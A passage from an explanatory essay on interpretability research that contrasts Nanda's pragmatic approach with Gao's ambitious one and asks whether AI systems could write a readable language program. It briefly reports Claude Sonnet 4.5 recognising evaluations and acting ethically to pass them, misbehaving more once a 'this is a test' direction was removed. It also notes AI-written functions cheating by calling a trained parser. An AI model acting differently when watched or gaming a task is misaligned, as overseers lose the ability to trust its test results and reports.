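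He still thinks the field is worth funding. He used to think interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a medium one. Olah had described similarly lowered goals in 2021. He said that if researchers couldn't understand a whole model, they might understand part of it, such as whether it is being manipulative. If that failed too, he said, they might at least catch some problems some of the time.

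*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, explains how this changed the work of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, improving measures such as how closely the rebuilt activations matched the originals. They came to think this work had taught them little about whether the method was useful. They now start with a task where success would show progress towards safety, and use the simplest method that works.

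*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of tests on which the model misbehaved had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented "this is a test", the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda notes that this simple adjustment did better than more complex methods.

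Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summed up the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". Nanda's team says more cautiously that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach, but that they can't rule it out with more time and investment. They don't ask everyone to stop trying.

Gao, who led OpenAI's work on models with mostly zero weights, defends the attempt in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be wrong. A real debugger lets a programmer stop the program and inspect everything, which often shows at once that several assumptions were mistaken. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models, so he wants to know why a method works, since that knowledge should stay useful longer than the method.

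Gao sees progress since the 2022 study of Mary and John, whose explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that this comparison favours the newer work, because his team trained special models that are easier to read.

Gao also writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones. He sees this as a reason for optimism, because a field with a hard test it hasn't passed can at least measure its progress. His next target is an "interpretable GPT-1", a readable model as capable as GPT-2's smaller predecessor. Studying it might teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Gao acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible.

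The disagreement is partly about what to do if full understanding is only a remote possibility. The commenter who thought it unattainable still wanted people to work on many of Gao's projects, and mainly disliked the habit of pointing to a wonderful and probably impossible result. On the other side, a commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted the uses of their theories, and that demanding a clear use within ten years drives out the curiosity behind great discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly argues that when researchers judge methods by their results on a practical task, they keep whatever scores well and stop pursuing understanding.

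Reviews from 2026 don't settle the disagreement. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the field's aim as working out and testing the algorithm that a model runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that models designed to be readable could combine the two approaches, because they are a practical change made for an ambitious purpose, but it says it is unclear whether they can lead to complete understanding. One of the posts that linked to Gao's, from January 2026, is titled "AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters", which suggests that interpreting a model as large as GPT-1 is still a long way off.

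Even if Nanda is wrong about what is feasible, the change in research goals makes it less likely that anyone will write the explicit program. Finding the direction in a model's activations that represents "this is a test" doesn't make it any clearer how the model writes English, so researchers who are satisfied with such methods won't produce a readable version of GPT-3 as a by-product.

### Code that AI systems write

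AI systems may be able to do most of the work. They now write most of the code at some laboratories, and writing a billion lines is more practical for them than for people working at the pace of Cyc's staff. An AI system could write a program that predicts the next word, measure its loss on new text, revise it and repeat.

Segerie favours writing the program over reading the weights. He compares this to a programmer who finds a bug in code she doesn't understand and may do better to rewrite that part than to repair it. Bushnaq thinks reverse engineering would be easier, because the algorithms nobody knows how to write are already in the network.

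An AI system's own fluency probably wouldn't help it much to write the program, since Claude couldn't correctly report even how it added two numbers. The system would have to work out the rules of English by experiment, as linguists do, though it could run far more experiments.

So far, Claude has written functions that imitate the attention patterns of attention heads, and GPT-4 Turbo has written correct programs for about half of the simple tasks that Michaud and colleagues used to test MIPS. No program of this kind writes English. An AI system could also cheat by calling a trained parser, as some of Claude's functions did, or by including a large table of fitted numbers. A fair rule would allow numbers, since a good program has to represent how likely different readings of a sentence are, but would require that someone can say what each number measures.

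The larger problem is that an AI system that revises code only to reduce the loss is doing another kind of training, and the loss does not reward readability. The 300-line sorting program that Friedman and colleagues extracted shows the likely result, since it is unclear as a whole even though every line is clear. A person who read 1,000 lines every working day would need about 4,000 years to read a billion lines.

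If an AI system wrote the program, that might not matter to Tegmark and Omohundro. They want code that a machine can check, and their plan works even if nobody reads the code, provided that someone can specify what it should do. For Olah, the mystery would remain. Bushnaq's test would also lose its purpose. In that test, writing the program shows that the writer understands language, so the test could show at most that the AI system does.

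People might still learn something from such a program. The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concept from well-chosen chess problems, without reading its weights. An AI system that had written a billion lines about English could perhaps pick out the most general rules and teach them with examples in the same way. People would then have to check that the program used those rules and that the AI system hadn't made up a plausible account.
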